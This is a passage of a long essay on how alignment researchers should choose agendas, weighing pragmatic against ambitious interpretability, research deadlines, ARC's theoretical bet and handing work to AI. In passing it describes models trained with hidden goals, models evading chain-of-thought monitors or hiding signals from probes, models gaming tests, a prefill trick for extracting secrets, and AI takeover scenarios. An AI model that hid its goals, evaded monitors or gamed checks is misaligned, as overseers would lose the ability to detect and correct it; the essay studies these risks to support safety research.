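Days later, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, agrees that a field needs good empirical feedback and thinks ambitious interpretability already has it.

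One of Gao's measures is whether people can explain when a feature of the network activates. Researchers write an explanation, use it to simulate the activations, put them into the model, and check whether the model still works. Another is whether a proposed circuit is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers disrupt everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Nobody is close to a perfect score on either. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and work up to the stronger ones.

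He gives an example of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because they trained new models to be easier to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

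This is a good answer to the charge that ambitious interpretability has no feedback, but it doesn't fully answer the pragmatic team. A test on which everything scores zero can't separate a promising technique from a hopeless one, so for now it very rarely gives useful feedback. The weaker tests instead measure how well people understand small models, in the hope that this will lead to understanding large ones. Gao thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, but nobody has built an interpretable GPT-1 yet.

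He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that researchers who understand why a method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. A commenter on his post adds that pragmatic methods are limited, because developers who find a signal of bad behaviour inside a model and train against it also reward the model for hiding the signal. Someone who understands the model in detail might be able to fix the cause instead.

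Another commenter doubts that the goal is coherent, because AI systems contain far too much detail for one person to hold in mind, and answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If Gao would settle for answers that are just more robust than usual, the commenter says, it isn't clear why this counts as ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wants most of this work in the field's portfolio, because it is more likely to apply to very different future systems.

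The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want empirical tests and want the other's work to continue, but they disagree about whether the tests should measure understanding or usefulness.

### The "pragmatic trap"

Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers can't judge their work by both its performance on a safety task and how much it teaches them about the model. Working with a model's internals is slow and difficult. If projects continue only when they beat simple methods on a safety task, the ones that continue may not be the ones that taught anyone how the model works. Pragmatic interpretability could then improve the metric more slowly than ordinary engineering and produce less understanding than basic research.

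Yogesh's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers say that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model might report structure that isn't there. Yogesh thinks such a method could fail both as science and as safety monitoring.

The pragmatic team's partial answer is to test understanding with a proxy task. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But Google DeepMind notes that the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some of the successful approaches amounted to a clever search of the text, so someone could pass such a test without understanding much.

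*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, proposes a measurable target that should also reward understanding. Researchers would train an AI assistant on a task it could do well only by learning how another model works, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. The assistant would have to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. However, the assistant would have the complete understanding, and people would see only what passed through the list.

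### Does tighter feedback speed up the real work?

The pragmatic team's argument depends on proxy tasks speeding up learning and on the lessons carrying over to the real goal. The evidence for faster learning is fairly good. The team spent months improving reconstruction scores without changing its mind about SAEs, then changed it soon after trying them on tasks. Two published sets of experiments support the negative verdict, but they aren't independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan are authors of both. There is also no comparison group, and a team that spent the same year on different SAE research might have learned something the proxy tasks couldn't show.

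The tests were also narrower than the team's original hope, which was that SAEs might give an interpretable version of any activation. The team found that SAEs were poor classifiers, but this is strong evidence against that hope only if a method that will eventually succeed should already beat linear probes. Early versions of good ideas often lose to mature simple methods. However, researchers had predicted that SAE-based classifiers would generalise better and were largely wrong, so their reasons for optimism now deserve less trust.

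Evidence that success on proxy tasks carries over to the real goal is much thinner. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe two years of work by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which includes Nanda's group. They report that the interpretability researchers helped put probes into the company's production defences against misuse. This is a real benefit and favours simple methods. But these probes help catch people who misuse a model, while a probe for scheming would have to work on a model that might be trying to evade it.

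The same report contains a good example of a misleading proxy. Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before answering. Shah and Farquhar say that a couple of years earlier, the prevailing view was that this text is often unfaithful to the model's real reasons and therefore useless for monitoring. They thought this was a mistake, because the unfaithfulness tends to appear on easy tasks, which the model can solve without the text. In their experiments, models struggled to evade monitors on hard tasks, where they need to write out their reasoning.

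Researchers who had dropped chain-of-thought monitoring because of results on easy tasks would have abandoned what the team now considers one of the most useful safety tools, despite having quick and clear feedback the whole time. The team is describing an argument it believes it won, so its account may be flattering, but feedback on easy tasks could plausibly mislead researchers in this way, and the same thing could easily happen elsewhere.

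Proxy results can also stop holding as models improve. Researchers can get current models to reveal secrets by writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. A commenter under the pragmatic post expects this to work less well as models become more capable and learn to watch for it. The commenter suggests testing that now by teaching a current model about the trick and seeing whether it still works. More researchers should run checks like this before relying on a proxy result, because they help show how well it is likely to hold for later models.

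The problem is worst for the risks people worry about most. Shah and Farquhar write that a project in alignment evaluation is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Automated audits of model behaviour are easy to do, but it isn't clear that they matter for catastrophic risk. A test that still worked on a model trying to deceive its testers would matter a great deal, but they think it looks very hard to build. If they are right, moving researchers towards agendas with good proxies will move them away from work on deception, however carefully each one chooses.

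Google DeepMind advises people to wait when the available proxies are very poor, and to study the problem once models have advanced enough. This makes sense for a researcher with other good options, but it is riskier for the whole field because some problems may become testable only shortly before they become dangerous.

### Do breakthroughs come in steps?

The team's view that long-term progress breaks down into shorter steps is harder to test. Richard objected in a comment on the post that people can hardly ever say in advance how the work behind the most important breakthroughs will matter. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to produce results within ten years. Rohin replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements, and that researchers can substantially reduce the risk from AI through such improvements.

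They may both be right, since most progress could be incremental while a few of the largest advances aren't. Whether an additional researcher should try for a large advance then depends on how many people are already trying and on whether safety needs one.

Richard also worries that proxy-driven work will drift. A project to stop models from behaving differently when tested might start by trying to fix the models and end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. That could be valuable, but it would be a different agenda, even if the name stayed the same.

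*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses a historical example to defend research driven by curiosity. Venetian glassmakers were already making spectacles, which were very useful, when Galileo ground Murano glass into telescope lenses and looked at the sky. He had no practical reason to do this, and he found the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, wants researchers to ask what thinking is with the same freedom. After a reader objected that Galileo had a serious question in mind, Bau agreed and added more about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

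Galileo's example is a good argument for choosing questions without an obvious use, but it gives little support for working through years without results, because he got an answer as soon as he looked. It is also a success chosen in hindsight, and the people who pointed new instruments at things and saw nothing are mostly forgotten. A better historical example against tight feedback would be someone who had no results for a decade and was right to continue.

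### Is two weeks long enough?

The two-week limit makes a strong assumption about how quickly good directions show signs of working. Suppose a direction has a 30% chance of being good. If half of good directions show some sign within two weeks, then seeing none should lower that chance to 18%, and trying something else is probably better. If only 10% of good directions show a sign that quickly, the chance is still 28% and the researcher has learned almost nothing.

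The pragmatic post contains an example of the slower kind. Researchers supervised by Lindsey began with a vague question about what "the Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, really is. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the Assistant. This led to concrete tests, such as whether strengthening it makes a model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for proxy tasks from the start. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have stopped it at about the point where it began to work.

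The team's explanation is that Lindsey's group has unusual advantages. Its members have good judgment about what to pursue, and they are often the first to study a new frontier model, so they are likely to find something interesting. The team expects that most readers lack these advantages and should keep to the limit. But a researcher studying a new model should see signs of progress sooner than most people, so she should need less time. Someone working on a harder and more familiar problem would usually need longer.

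The team does say the right period varies and that areas such as designing new architectures need more time. A sensible version of the rule would have each researcher estimate, before starting, how likely a good direction is to show something by the deadline. If the estimate is 10%, finding nothing by then is only weak evidence against the direction.

### Do researchers persist too long?

The team also recommends becoming more pragmatic because it thinks that researchers tend to stay too long on unproductive work, and that their enjoyment of curiosity-driven science draws more of them to it than its value justifies. Gao sees the opposite bias, because a more rigorous explanation of a network often looks no more impressive than an earlier, sloppier one, so few people want to write the paper.

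Both biases are plausible, and neither side offers data on their size. The pragmatic team says it is hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability in 2025, but the estimate was made too early to include people who moved because of the post. Shah and Farquhar believe the pivot has since significantly influenced interpretability research outside the company. If so, advice that was right for the marginal researcher in December 2025 may no longer be right.

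The evidence so far hasn't settled the disagreement about mechanistic interpretability. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track towards something like an MRI scan for AI models. The disagreement also predates most of the results. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, one participant said that a field is much healthier when people can evaluate its work in simple ways. Another wondered whether an approach needs a carefully worked-out theory of change, or whether it only needs to seem promising in some way.

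## Deadlines and long-horizon theoretical bets

The slow agendas in the previous section were worth starting only for a very large prize, and the calculation assumed the prize would be worth the same whenever it came. Many alignment researchers think it won't be. If developers build AI systems too powerful to correct before anyone knows how to align them, a solution found afterwards is useless, so researchers have a deadline whose date they don't know.

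### How a deadline discounts the future

Suppose the window for useful results has a 20% chance of closing each year. A one-year project then has an 80% chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project has a 33% chance. A payoff n years away is worth 0.8ⁿ of its full value. More generally, a constant yearly chance q of the window closing gives a discount factor of 1 − q, as in Katehakis and Derman's interpretation. A researcher who cares as much about 2040 as about next year can still discount at this rate, because she might never get to use what she finds.

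If she has time for only one project, the five-year project is the better choice only if it is worth more than about 2.4 times as much as the one-year project (0.80 divided by 0.33), after accounting for each project's chance of working.

But she can usually follow one short project with another. Over five years, she expects to finish 0.80 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 2.69 one-year projects before the window closes. To match that, the five-year project must be worth 8.2 short ones, compared with five if there were no deadline.

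| Yearly chance that the window closes | Five-year project finishes in time | Short projects it must be worth, if she can do only one project | Short projects it must be worth, if she can keep doing short ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 59% | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| 20% | 33% | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 33% | 13% | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 3% | 16 | 31 |

The last column assumes an endless supply of equally good short projects. If she starts with the best and each later one is worth a fifth less than the one before, the figure for a 20% chance falls from 8.2 to 6.1.

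The same 8.2 threshold applies if she wants to do one project of each kind and must choose the order. Postponing the five-year project by a year reduces its value by a fifth, while postponing the one-year project by five years reduces its value by two-thirds. Doing the short project first is therefore better unless the long one is worth more than 8.2 times as much.

This changes if she can't start the long project later, perhaps because the only team that understands it is about to break up. She must then either start it now, and do the short project afterwards if the window is still open, or do only the short project. To justify starting now, the long project has to be worth only 1.6 times as much as the short one. So people who want a theoretical agenda to start immediately need to explain why it can't start next year, and the time it will take isn't a sufficient reason by itself.

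### Uncertain deadlines favour long projects

Few researchers know the yearly chance of the window closing. Suppose a researcher thinks it is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, which averages 20%. A one-year project finishes in time 80% of the time, just as it would if she knew the chance was 20%. But a five-year project finishes in time 44% of the time instead of 33%, because it has a good chance of finishing if the window is closing slowly and would probably have failed anyway if it is closing quickly. If she can do only one project, the long one needs to be worth 1.8 times as much as the short one to justify choosing it, instead of 2.4 times.

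Her discount rate also falls over time. If the window is still open after two years, she should give more weight to the slower rate, which lowers her estimate of the yearly chance that it closes from 20% to about 15%. A researcher who applies her average forecast as a constant rate will undervalue long projects.

A known deadline works differently. If it is exactly six years away, a five-year project started now loses no value, but if it is four years away, the project is worthless unless partial results have some value.

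Forecast timelines have become short. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that full automation of AI research could easily be several months or several years away. Two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year someone could have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If alignment research could no longer help after that event, and the chance stayed the same every year, a five-year project would have to be worth about 13 one-year projects to match five of them done in sequence. Christiano's estimate, though, covers only a single year and assumes that nobody slows down.

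### The case for theory despite the deadline

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agency, thinks this arithmetic matters much less than it seems to. In *The Plan*, from 2021, he put his median forecast for AGI at 10 to 15 years, but said that timelines would have to fall to about 18 to 24 months before he changed his strategy much. That is roughly how long he would need to build something from the best understanding available at the time. With more time than that, he expected improving that understanding to be the most valuable thing he could do.

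Wentworth argues that theoretical work can be useful before it is complete. If a five-year project delivers a fifth of its value each year, a deadline counts against it no more than it would against five one-year projects. His example is his own work on abstraction, which studies how a system summarises the world in high-level concepts such as "tree". If he learned that AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months improving his methods for extracting these concepts, and then apply them to interpreting neural networks.

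He also argues that quick iteration can't replace this understanding. He compares today's proxy measures of alignment to a glider's range, which engineers could improve forever without getting any closer to the moon. He says engineers got from castles to skyscrapers by learning about materials and structures, not just by building taller stone towers.

Wentworth's strategy requires him to know when about two years remain. If the window has a constant chance of closing, there is never such a moment. Someone who accepts Christiano's range of months to years might conclude that the two-year mark has already passed.

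*The Plan* also contains a milestone: Wentworth expected that within about five years, work on agency and alignment would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a roadmap and a set of tools. Those years are nearly over, and interpretability researchers still disagree about what would count as progress. But he said it was an open question whether anyone else would adopt the new approach, so the field's disagreement doesn't show that he was wrong. A funder would find it hard to learn much from a milestone like this.

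In a 2024 postmortem, he argued that alignment research as a whole had gone wrong because the field rewards people for working on tractable problems instead of the bottlenecks. This can happen even if every researcher is sincere. People who work on tractable problems have results to show, so they can more easily get funding and attract and train newcomers.

Suppose half of a field works on tractable problems and half on bottlenecks, and the first group grows by 30% a year while the second grows by 10%. After ten years, only 16% of the field would be working on bottlenecks, even if nobody had switched agendas. A funder who worried only about researchers giving up on theory too soon would miss this shift.

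The diagnosis has weaknesses. Tractability is a good reason to choose a problem, since work on a bottleneck that nobody knows how to approach may achieve nothing. Researchers also disagree about which problems are the bottlenecks, and many whom Wentworth would accuse of avoiding the hard part believe they are working on it. The pragmatic interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind see the opposite bias, towards staying too long on unproductive questions. Each side can attribute the other's choices to incentives, so these explanations don't help a funder decide who is right. Wentworth's view gets some support from Shah and Farquhar's remark that projects in alignment evaluation are rarely both important and tractable.

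### ARC's bet

Paul Christiano also thinks the safety community undervalues ambitious theory, but he uses numbers in his argument. He led alignment at OpenAI and later AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he returned to ARC as its executive director, and he explained why in *Returning to ARC*.

He sorts most current alignment research into three groups. Some researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, to make good behaviour more likely. Others build monitoring and controls that would stop a model from taking over, or change training so that it doesn't reward takeover attempts. Others try to detect misalignment.

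Christiano thinks all of these approaches are worth pursuing but might fail together. Capable models might learn to game their training however developers set it up. Controls stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Detecting a misaligned model doesn't help much if nobody knows how to fix it. He gives a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, existing methods will break down to the point where developers can't get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

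If that happened, current work would have given researchers time to develop a new approach, probably months or years. Christiano expects this period to be chaotic. Immediate threats would take up most of people's attention, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks good but isn't. He therefore wants people to do some of the thinking in advance.

Christiano also doubts that waiting would make the problem easier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team advised researchers without a good proxy to wait for more advanced models, but he wouldn't count on learning much that way. He thinks a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to get a reward differs mainly in ability from one that would try to take over the US government.

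### What ARC is trying to do

ARC wants to find explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does in training. It would use these to predict how the network will behave in other situations, then train against any bad behaviour it predicts. Ordinary training can penalise only what a model does in the situations developers put it in, so a model that behaves well there but badly elsewhere goes unpenalised.

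"Explanation" has an unusual meaning here. Someone who wants to know how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem can give it a thousand problems and count the correct answers. ARC wants to estimate the rate more efficiently, by analysing the network's computation instead of running it. People don't need to be able to read the explanation, which is an important difference from the ambitious interpretability that Gao defends.

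Christiano describes how this would work for a chess program. Someone who used the explanation to estimate the program's chance of winning would get a lower number in games where it wasn't trying, because the explanation would include whatever made it play badly. They would never learn from the explanation that "the model isn't trying". They could also estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something terribly wrong, and that number should jump when a model began a takeover. This wouldn't catch a takeover that an investigation would miss, and Christiano considers catching those a much harder problem.

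ARC's plan depends on two claims. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation that people could in principle find, as mathematicians and physicists usually assume. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Developers find behaviours by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step during training, and ARC hopes to find explanations the same way.

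| Question | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Do existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman? | 20–30% |
| Do surprising computations have good explanations? | Very likely |
| Is finding the explanation not much harder than finding the behaviour? | Below 50% |
| Will ARC reach its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI replaces its researchers? | About 10% |
| How much will its next few years of work reduce the risk of an AI takeover? | By a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6% |
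| If the bet fails, will ARC know within 6–12 months? | "A significant probability" |

The reduction from 20% to 19.6% looks tiny beside a 10% chance of success because it counts only what ARC adds, and someone else might find the same methods later. If success would cut a 20% risk in half, it would be worth ten percentage points, so a reduction of 0.4 points would mean that ARC's work raises the chance of success by at most four points.

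Christiano argues that few other uses of the same resources compare with this one. If every project of this size were as promising, he says, some would succeed and the risk would fall a lot. If each project removed 2% of whatever risk remained, ten would reduce a 20% risk to 16.3%, and fifty would reduce it to 7.3%. This works only if the projects can fail independently, and Christiano warns that bets on how models generalise are highly correlated.

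### Why failing quickly matters

According to Christiano, ARC's bet can fail within a year. If he is right, it would largely avoid the usual objection to long-horizon theoretical bets, which is that nobody can tell whether they are failing, so they take years of work whether or not they are sound.

Suppose a five-year project has a 10% chance of success and the window has a 20% chance of closing each year. If researchers learn nothing before the end, the project must produce something worth 82 one-year projects to justify the time. Suppose instead that 70% of the projects that will fail do so visibly in the first year. The team then has a 63% chance of being able to stop after one year, and the required value falls to 46 one-year projects. The chance of success is still 10%, but the expected value of the one-year projects the team gives up falls by almost half.

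Under these assumptions, a first year without bad news raises the chance of success from 10% to 27%, so the team should be much more willing to commit to the other four. For the slow agendas in the previous section, only good news could arrive, so a year without news lowered the chance of success.

ARC's definition of an explanation makes it possible to see when one fails, because an explanation either estimates a network's behaviour more efficiently than sampling does or it doesn't. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

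It can't yet explain even the simplest networks. He says that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has 432 parameters, compared with trillions in frontier models. A commenter claims to have calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo models, including that one, exactly from their weights, but keeps the code private, so outsiders can't check the claim.

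Christiano doesn't say which result, by which month, would count as failure, and a team that believes in its idea can usually find a reason to give itself another six months. If ARC wrote down its tests in advance, its funders would get the benefit he describes. Otherwise they would have to trust the team to recognise its own failure, as they would with any other theoretical agenda.

### The arguments against ARC

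Christiano gave one of the main arguments against his own project in a reply to a commenter. He thinks it is fairly likely that existing methods could in principle handle broadly superhuman AI but that an AI takes over anyway because developers implement those methods badly. If so, technical people might do more good by improving existing methods and getting companies to use them.

He says his overall probability of an AI takeover is similar to the 20–30% he gives to existing methods breaking down. If both are 25% and half of the breakdowns would end in a takeover, breakdowns would account for 12.5 percentage points of the takeover risk. The other half of the risk would come from cases where existing methods could have worked. ARC's tools might help in those cases too, but they wouldn't be strictly necessary.

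The commenter Christiano was answering thinks he is too optimistic about existing methods. In this commenter's view, most of what companies call alignment is reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour. Recent cybersecurity incidents happened at roughly similar rates in models from companies with very different alignment efforts. The commenter says no technique in use has a real chance of scaling further. Christiano gives more weight to careful adjustments of training. But if the commenter is right, the chance that existing methods break down is well above 30%, and the case for a backup plan like ARC's is stronger.

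Other critics doubt the plan itself. One argues that alignment depends on the model, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens next, so nobody can determine whether a model is aligned from its computation alone. For example, following an instruction literally could be helpful or negligent depending on facts that aren't in the model. Even with a complete explanation of the computation, someone would still have to decide which parts mattered. The critic accepts that ARC's methods could check narrower properties, such as whether a system accessed data it shouldn't have.

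Christiano partly concedes this in a reply to someone else. ARC is starting with computations whose meaning it can define exactly, and will then move to things people can observe. The hardest step is to refer to something nobody can define well, like a real diamond as opposed to whatever makes a sensor register one. He has ideas for that step but says they are far from complete.

Another commenter asks why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations. Christiano answers that a model can behave exactly like a good model in training, but an explanation also covers what the model would do in other situations. That answers the question if ARC succeeds completely, but an explanation of only most of a network would still leave room for gaming.

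The project also faces practical objections. AI systems might keep learning after release, so that an explanation of last month's weights no longer applies, and groups of interacting agents might behave in ways that no explanation of a single model would predict. A compact explanation of how a network performs a cognitive task might show developers how to build a more efficient network, which could bring the deadline closer. One commenter is confident that the project will fail, and Christiano himself estimates that failure is the most likely outcome.

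### Handing unfinished theory to AI

The calculations so far mostly treated an unfinished project as worthless. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that people could hand even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to future AI systems to finish. Without such an agenda, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. They could direct it best on the subjects they already understood best, so progress made in the months before AI takes over the research could still be valuable.

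This applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, where human researchers may need decades. Nesov's argument requires only a period in which AI systems are good enough to do the research and still follow instructions, so it doesn't depend on long timelines being likely.

His argument reduces the penalty for long projects. Suppose the window has a 20% chance of closing each year, and if it closes during a five-year project, there is a 30% chance that AI researchers complete the project in time because of the human work already done. That help raises the project's chance of success from 33% to 53%. If the researcher can do only one project and a short one gets no such help, the long one must be worth 1.5 times as much to be the better choice, instead of 2.4 times.

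The 30% has to be the difference the human work makes, because AI systems might have solved the problem anyway. Several objections in the comments are reasons to think this number is small.

- **Opportunity cost.** An hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on testing current systems or on policy. The commenter who makes this point thinks short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of about ten.
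- **Bad ideas.** If current theory is on the wrong track, handing it over could entrench the mistake. The same commenter would prefer to give AI systems less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about method and checking.
- **Motivated reasoning.** Theorists have an obvious interest in an argument that lets them carry on as before.
- **Untrustworthy AI.** A misaligned system might not do the research honestly. Nesov's plan needs some other method to be good enough to get useful work out of it.

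Another objection is that AI companies might never do the research. A commenter argues that if company leaders don't respect an agenda, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, so theorists should work on making their case credible. They should also leave engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy.

A reply under the same post says this puts too much weight on company leaders. It argues that no company has stayed far ahead for long, and that if just one sells access to its best model, outside researchers can use it on whatever they like. Others answer that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling models that were too useful to criminals. A 90-day lead could also become enormous if AI progress accelerated.

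This dispute affects which theorists should be optimistic. An agenda that needs a few people and a rented model is in a much better position than one that needs thousands of chips in a company's data centre. ARC is already acting on a version of Nesov's idea by recruiting someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

Christiano has a more cautious view of the hand-off. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while AI progress accelerates. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that this period will be too messy for people to start ambitious projects that nobody has organised in advance. Together, these views support Nesov's main claim. If people are going to rely on AI systems to solve alignment, it would help to have a well-defined problem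 ready for them.

### Does human work add to AI work or multiply it?

How much early theory is worth also depends on how human and AI research combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel distinguishes two possibilities in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025). In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, no matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of AI researchers, so the value of the AI's effort depends on how well those people understand the subject.

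Suppose people have contributed 10 units of understanding and AI systems will contribute 1,000 units of effort. In the additive model, one more human unit raises the total by about 0.1%, from 1,010 to 1,011. In the multiplicative model, it raises the product by 10%, from 10,000 to 11,000. As AI effort grows, the additive gain shrinks towards zero, while the multiplicative gain stays at 10%.

People who say that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before very powerful AI arrives, implicitly use the additive model. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks some of them may simply lack ideas, though he accepts that their reasoning has some logic. He suggests that in the multiplicative model, what a researcher learns today could be worth ten times as much later, so researchers should choose ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete.

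A commenter accepts that supervision could be the bottleneck but draws a different conclusion. A researcher who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem could study that problem so that she can supervise them as a professor supervises graduate students. Or she could work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking AI systems that do more than people can easily follow. The commenter expects scalable oversight to help more, because the main limit will be whether anyone can safely use the most powerful models, and because it would also help with everyone else's problems.

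Gietelink Oldenziel replies that nobody can measure that safety without the fundamental science. Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost zero to 99%, so a claim to have kept the risk constant while using a stronger model has no clear meaning. The commenter answers that experts should disagree much less about a particular model used in a particular way, and that a company could compare two plans by how much each one worries its safety team. That comparison would be enough to choose between the plans, but not to show that either is safe.

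The multiplicative model has a drawback for theorists. Another commenter says that language models help him only with questions whose answers he almost knows, because he can then spot wrong answers, and suggests that some people's competence might count as negative. In the example above, a researcher with an understanding of −10 would turn 1,000 units of AI effort into a large amount of misleading work. This is a version of the bad-ideas objection to Nesov's plan, and it is a strong reason for theorists to test their ideas before handing them over.

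The commenter who favours oversight also lists three kinds of problem to work on before crunch time. The first must be solved before AI can safely speed up research at all. The second, which includes policy and very conceptual work, will stay hard to speed up. The third is hard to speed up now, but a few years of human effort could turn it into something AI systems can do quickly. The commenter's example is ARC's theoretical work. If ARC could define exactly what it was looking for, computers could do most of the search. This is a more modest goal for theory than solving alignment before the deadline, and a team could plausibly reach it in time.

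### Planning for short or long timelines

A researcher who is unsure about the deadline also has to decide which possible deadline to plan for. People who favour planning for an early one point out that if AGI comes soon, few others will have had the chance to help, so each person's work counts for more. Useful plans are also easier to make in that case, because the AI systems involved will resemble today's.

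They add that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long one is easier than the reverse. Someone who prepares for three years can still begin a longer project if AGI hasn't arrived, but someone who is two years into a ten-year project when it arrives can't go back and prepare for short timelines.

This is true only if the long project still fits after the short one. Suppose the window is equally likely to close in three years or in twelve, and that the short plan takes three years. If the long plan takes nine years or less, she should do the short one first, since the delay doesn't lower her chance of finishing the long one. If the long plan takes ten years, she can't finish it if she does the short one first. She should begin with the long plan if it is worth more than twice as much, even though she has a 50% chance of getting nothing. Agendas that need many years of sequential work,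 or a generation of newly trained researchers, are the most likely not to fit after a short project.

People who plan for longer timelines have other reasons. A student will have much more influence in ten years, so her best opportunities may come if AGI arrives late. Money and trained researchers also build up over time. One commenter on Nesov's post adds that superintelligence might take much longer even if something close to AGI arrives soon. The commenter also says that people wrongly treat their most likely scenario as certain.

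Two researchers with the same forecast of when AGI will arrive might reasonably plan for different dates because they disagree about the size of the risk. One who thinks disaster is unlikely overall might expect most of the danger to come from an unusually early AGI, when nobody is ready, and plan for that. Another who thinks disaster is almost certain if AGI comes soon might plan for later dates, because those are the only cases where her work could change the outcome.

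## What switching costs

A researcher who revises her forecast of the deadline may also want to change her agenda. Under most of the rules so far, she loses nothing by switching, but in practice it sets her back in several ways.

A researcher who switches areas loses some months to reading, asking basic questions and making mistakes that people in the new area stopped making long ago. She also leaves tools and knowledge behind. Leo Gao, who defended ambitious interpretability, points out that someone settled in a niche has baseline code that already works, knows the context, and knows the easiest way to get enough results for an acceptable paper. She can take some of the code with her, but her sense of which experiments tend to work is harder to reuse.

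Her move also sets back her colleagues, and she may not take that into account. A three-person project can stall when one member leaves, because explaining half-finished work to a replacement is slow. But colleagues can also make a move easier. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024) found in *Collaboration and topic switches in science* that scholars are more likely to start on a new topic the more they have collaborated before. Perhaps a collaborator who knows the topic helps them learn it faster, though collaborators may simply change what a person finds interesting.

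A researcher who switches agendas also loses depth, which is harder to see. If her output on the old agenda would have kept growing, she loses the difference between that output and what she produces on the new agenda every year until she catches up. The years she has already spent matter only to the extent that they gave her skills she can't use on the new agenda.

### When a move pays for itself

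Suppose a researcher's familiar agenda gives one result a year. A new agenda has a 25% chance of giving two a year and a 75% chance of giving half a result a year, and one year's work would show her which. If switching doesn't reduce her output, she should try the new agenda, because she can go back after a bad year. If each switch does reduce it, she loses some output when she moves to the new agenda, and there is a 75% chance that she will switch back a year later and lose more.

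| | Discount factor 0.9 (about ten years ahead) | Discount factor 0.5 (about two years ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected results if she stays | 10 | 2 |
| Expected results if she tries the new agenda and moves are free | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| The most each move can cost before she should stay | 15 months of output | 1 month of output |

She can accept losing more than a year of output at each move if she has ten years ahead of her, but only about a month if she has two.

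The same thing happens when a researcher already knows what both agendas are worth. Suppose her current agenda gives one result a year and she loses half a year's output by moving. She should move only if the other agenda gives more than 1.05 results a year when she has ten years to make up the loss, or more than 1.25 when she has two.

Short timelines to very powerful AI are a good reason to leave an agenda that can't deliver in time, but a poor reason to sample several agendas in a row, because the effort of entering each one then yields fewer years of work. This weakens the argument, often made by people who expect such AI soon, that researchers should move quickly between ideas.

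### Why the index stops working

The Gittins index scores each agenda using only information about that agenda. Banks and Sundaram proved in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (1994) that no such rule is optimal in general when there are switching costs.

Suppose two agendas reliably give 1.00 and 1.04 results a year, switching between them costs half a result, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving to the better agenda gains a discounted total of 0.4 of a result, which is less than the cost, so a researcher on either agenda should stay. If the scores rank the better agenda higher, a researcher on the other one who follows them will switch when she should stay.

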